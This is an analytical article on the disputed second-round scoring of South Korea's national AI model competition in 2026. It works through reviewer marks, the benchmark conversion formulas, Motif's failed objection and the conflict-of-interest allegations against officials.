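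On 18 August the ministry released only the averages and the gaps between first and last place. Two days later it added the top score for each item, and on 27 August it published the full scores. In the table below, scores marked "≈" are calculated from the published totals, averages and gaps, and could be off by about 0.1.

| Team | AAII (25) | NIA (15) | Reviewers (35) | Startup heads (15) | Public (10) | Total |
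|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | ≈8.8 | 13.4 | ≈29.3 | 11.6 | ≈7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | ≈9.3 | ≈13.3 | ≈29.2 | ≈10.8 | ≈7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | ≈7.8 | ≈12.8 | 29.5 | ≈11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

LG came third overall. This did not cost it anything, since all three surviving teams were promised the same number of GPUs.

### Last on the benchmark, first with the reviewers

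On the AAII scale, Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Yet the reviewers gave LG 29.5 points, the highest of the four, against an average of 28.75. LG's low AAII score was a surprise, because the company had led the benchmark part of the first evaluation.

The anonymous experts questioned this result in August. One told Kim that the reviewers' verdict should be "inevitably linked to the benchmark results". They wanted to see the detailed scores, the reviewers' questions, the companies' answers and the reviewers' qualifications, but not the reviewers' names. Park (2026), in *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, listed nine disclosures that someone had requested in a tip to Edaily, including how the organisers chose reviewers and excluded conflicts of interest, and how widely the anonymous marks varied.

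The ministry replied that it had never meant a single global benchmark to decide the competition, and that performance in Korean conditions, usability and industrial impact also mattered. According to Lee (2026), *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, the ministry had praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. Park quotes published comments in which the reviewers also praised LG's plans to work with international organisations and its distinctive AI agents.

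This partly explains the puzzle. The reviewers were not repeating the AAII, and 15 of their 35 points were for impact. Park argues they were really judging business plans. If so, a large company could fairly beat a startup with a stronger model. But the ministry has not published how LG's 29.5 points divide among the three headings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers gave LG high marks for its technology or mainly for its plans.

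LG's lead was also very narrow, at about 0.2 points over SK Telecom and 0.3 over Upstage. Each score averaged eight marks, so a single reviewer who took two points off LG could have put it level with SK Telecom. The larger gap was between Motif and the three original teams. If the reviewers were biased, it looks more like a bias towards those three than towards LG. But Motif joined months later and had less time to find partners and customers, which could explain the gap without any bias.

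### How much help LG would have needed

LG finished 3.2 points ahead of Motif. With everything else unchanged, the two would have tied if the reviewers had given LG 26.3 points instead of 29.5. The reviewers gave no team a mark that low, and Motif received 27.1. If LG had received 28.5, the average of the other three teams, it would have finished on 68.0 and still advanced, 2.2 points ahead of Motif. Even with Motif's mark, LG would have advanced by 0.8 points.

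Raising an average of eight marks by 3.2 takes 25.6 extra points, which is 3.2 from each of eight reviewers or 6.4 from each of four. One reviewer who favoured LG could raise its average by much less. Suppose a reviewer thinks LG deserves 28 but gives it 35, and the next highest mark is 32. The organisers drop the 35, so the 32, which they would otherwise have dropped, counts in place of the 28. LG's average rises by four eighths, or half a point.

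The calculation assumes that the reviewers marked Motif fairly. If they also marked Motif down, they would not have needed to inflate LG's score by so much. The reviewers put LG 2.4 points ahead of Motif, and the other parts of the evaluation added 0.8 points to make its overall lead 3.2. Their bias would therefore have saved LG only if a fair panel would have put Motif ahead by more than 0.8 points. Someone who thinks technical performance should dominate may find that quite plausible, given the 16-point gap on the AAII. The scores do not rule out decisive favouritism, but it would have required several reviewers to be badly wrong in the same direction.

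The people who tried the models gave LG about 4.8 points more than Motif, twice the reviewers' margin. If these users had rated the two equally, LG would have been eliminated. Their tests were not blind. 이 reported that the ministry had rejected blind testing since the first evaluation, arguing that people can identify a model from its answers to a few prompts. An anonymous source from one of the competing consortia said it was hard to rule out an effect from name recognition.

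LG led only among the public, by about a tenth of a point. Name recognition could well have helped it against a little-known startup, but it would have helped SK Telecom too, and people who trust a familiar brand are not doing so to please the minister. The startup heads, who are more likely than the public to care what the ministry thinks, gave SK Telecom their highest score.

### Other weights and another formula

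So far the calculations take the ministry's rules as given, but the choice of rules can favour a company too.

If the weights of the AAII and the reviewers were swapped, making the AAII worth 35 points and the reviewers 25, SK Telecom would score about 65.8, Upstage 65.3, LG 63.7 and Motif 62.8. The order would stay the same, though LG's lead over Motif would fall to 0.9 points. For LG and Motif to tie, the ministry would have had to move about 14 points from the reviewers to the AAII, so LG's survival does not depend on a small adjustment to these two weights.

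It does depend on how the ministry converted AAII scores into points. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four. The lead shrank because the AAII runs to 100 but was worth 25 points, so the conversion divides scores by four. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) gives Motif's exact score as 47.4, which converts to 11.9. Before the full scores came out, Park suspected that the Korean benchmark had eroded Motif's lead, but LG and Motif were only about 0.1 apart on that test.

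Another simple method would give the best team all 25 points and the others a proportional share. LG would then get about 16.4 for the AAII and finish on 77.6, while Motif would finish on 78.9. SK Telecom and Upstage would both be above 80, so LG would be eliminated. Whether LG or Motif goes out can therefore depend on the scoring method, even with the same test results and the same marks from reviewers and users.

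Neither formula is obviously right. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended the ministry's approach in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026). He argued that it would be a mistake to carry the whole gap in AAII scores into the result, because nobody can say exactly what a given gap means. He also noted that the index tests only English text. He thought 20% to 30% was a reasonable weight for an outside benchmark, but conceded that ten reviewers are a small sample for 35 points and that outsiders cannot reproduce their reasoning.

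There was also a dispute about whether Motif had tuned its model to the test. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data and helps developers improve weak benchmark results, announced that it had been Motif 3's "sole data partner". Two of the tests on which AfterQuery advertised Motif's results are part of the current AAII. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, said the company had bought the data to make its model better at agent tasks in general, and that the higher scores followed from that. According to Park, the ministry had asked Artificial Analysis to check for such tuning, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. The AAII result therefore stands, and the case for giving it limited weight has to rest on what the index does not measure.

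The timing is some evidence against the idea that officials picked the weights to rescue LG. When Artificial Analysis published its scores on 13 August, five days before the ministry's decision, 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, could already report how many points each part carried, so officials did not cut the AAII's weight after seeing LG come last. When they settled the plan, LG had come first in its most recent official benchmark, so they had little reason to think it needed protection from benchmarks.

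They could still have guessed that more points for usefulness and impact would suit a conglomerate. The ministry's reported statements also leave unclear whether the plan it agreed with the teams specified the conversion formula. It is even harder to test whether the choice of reviewers favoured LG. If organisers picked reviewers who preferred LG's approach, those reviewers could give it high marks in good faith, and the totals would look normal.

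### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted its elimination, but it filed an objection on 25 August and made it public two days later. According to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), the company asked for detailed scores, the reviewers' criteria and reasons, an explanation of the benchmark formula, and confirmation of whether the user tests had been blind. It also asked for a reassessment, but said it did not want to overturn the result or enter the third stage. 유 suggested a commercial motive, because Motif still had to sell its model and an official verdict of poor usability would make that harder. The reported demands did not mention Bae's years at LG.

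Bae responded the same day, in the speech in which he questioned whether the evaluation method was out of date. He said that developers still found the national models lacking and that the ministry would consider changing how it concentrated its investment and how it judged the results. His reported remarks were about the system as a whole and did not defend LG's marks or address Motif's complaints. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's AI policy chief, told reporters that officials reviewing the objection would look mainly for unfairness in procedure and form and would decide within 15 days.

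That evening the ministry published the full scores, as 선 (2026) reported in *과기부, 독파모 2차 평가 점수 공개···SKT 70.6점 1위*. Motif then questioned the reviewers' criteria and the make-up of the panel. Rival companies lost patience, and one, speaking anonymously to 장 and colleagues, compared Motif to a player who loses and then questions the referee's qualifications. The same company said that naming reviewers would rule them out of future panels, and that Korea had so few specialists that people had discussed bringing in professors from abroad. These companies had an interest in letting the result stand, but another of them agreed with Motif that outsiders could not tell how the organisers had chosen the reviewers or what standards they had applied.

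NIPA told Motif on 10 September that it had dismissed the objection, so Motif's elimination stands. The notice reportedly contained no reasons and no ruling on the points Motif had raised, and the ministry said it would explain the decision to the company separately, according to 김. The dismissal is weak evidence that LG deserved its marks, because the review was mainly about procedure and outsiders cannot check a decision given without reasons.

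### Ha Jung-woo and Upstage

Like Bae, Ha Jung-woo has faced accusations about the contest because of his past. Ha, the former presidential AI secretary, came from Naver and is now the standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee. On 10 November 2026, Cho Bae-sook of the People Power Party raised his links to Upstage in the National Assembly's budget committee, saying that while at Naver, Ha had been a technical adviser to Upstage and had owned 10,000 of its shares.

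Cho pointed out that Upstage had won a place in the project after Ha began working on AI policy, while Naver had lost its place. She also cited the 560 billion won Upstage had raised, including 130 billion from the National Growth Fund, and warned of a second Daejang-dong, the property scandal Park Jeong-ha had invoked in October. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung replied that no one person's influence could decide such a selection. He said that experts had chosen Upstage fairly and that Ha had played no part, as 이 (2026) reported in *野, 하정우-업스테이지 특혜 의혹 제기…정부 "영향력 없었다"*.

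Like the allegation against Bae, Cho's allegation rests on an official's link to a company and that company's result in the competition. An advisory role and shares are a more direct financial link than a former job, at least while the official still has them. But the shares Cho described date from Ha's time at Naver, and the reported exchange does not establish that he kept them in government. As reported, Cho also did not identify any step Ha took to help Upstage.

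South Korea's AI industry is small, and the government recruited its AI officials from the companies that were likely to compete. Bae also once worked at SK Telecom, so if Cho is right about Ha's role at Upstage, all three surviving teams have a past link to Bae or Ha. With so many connections, some winners would have them even in a fair contest.

Ha never ran the ministry that organised the contest, so Naver's elimination does not settle whether anyone helped LG, and neither would proof that Ha had helped Upstage. Such proof would matter to the case against Bae mainly if it showed how officials could influence the reviewers' marks, because people in Bae's ministry might then have been able to do the same.
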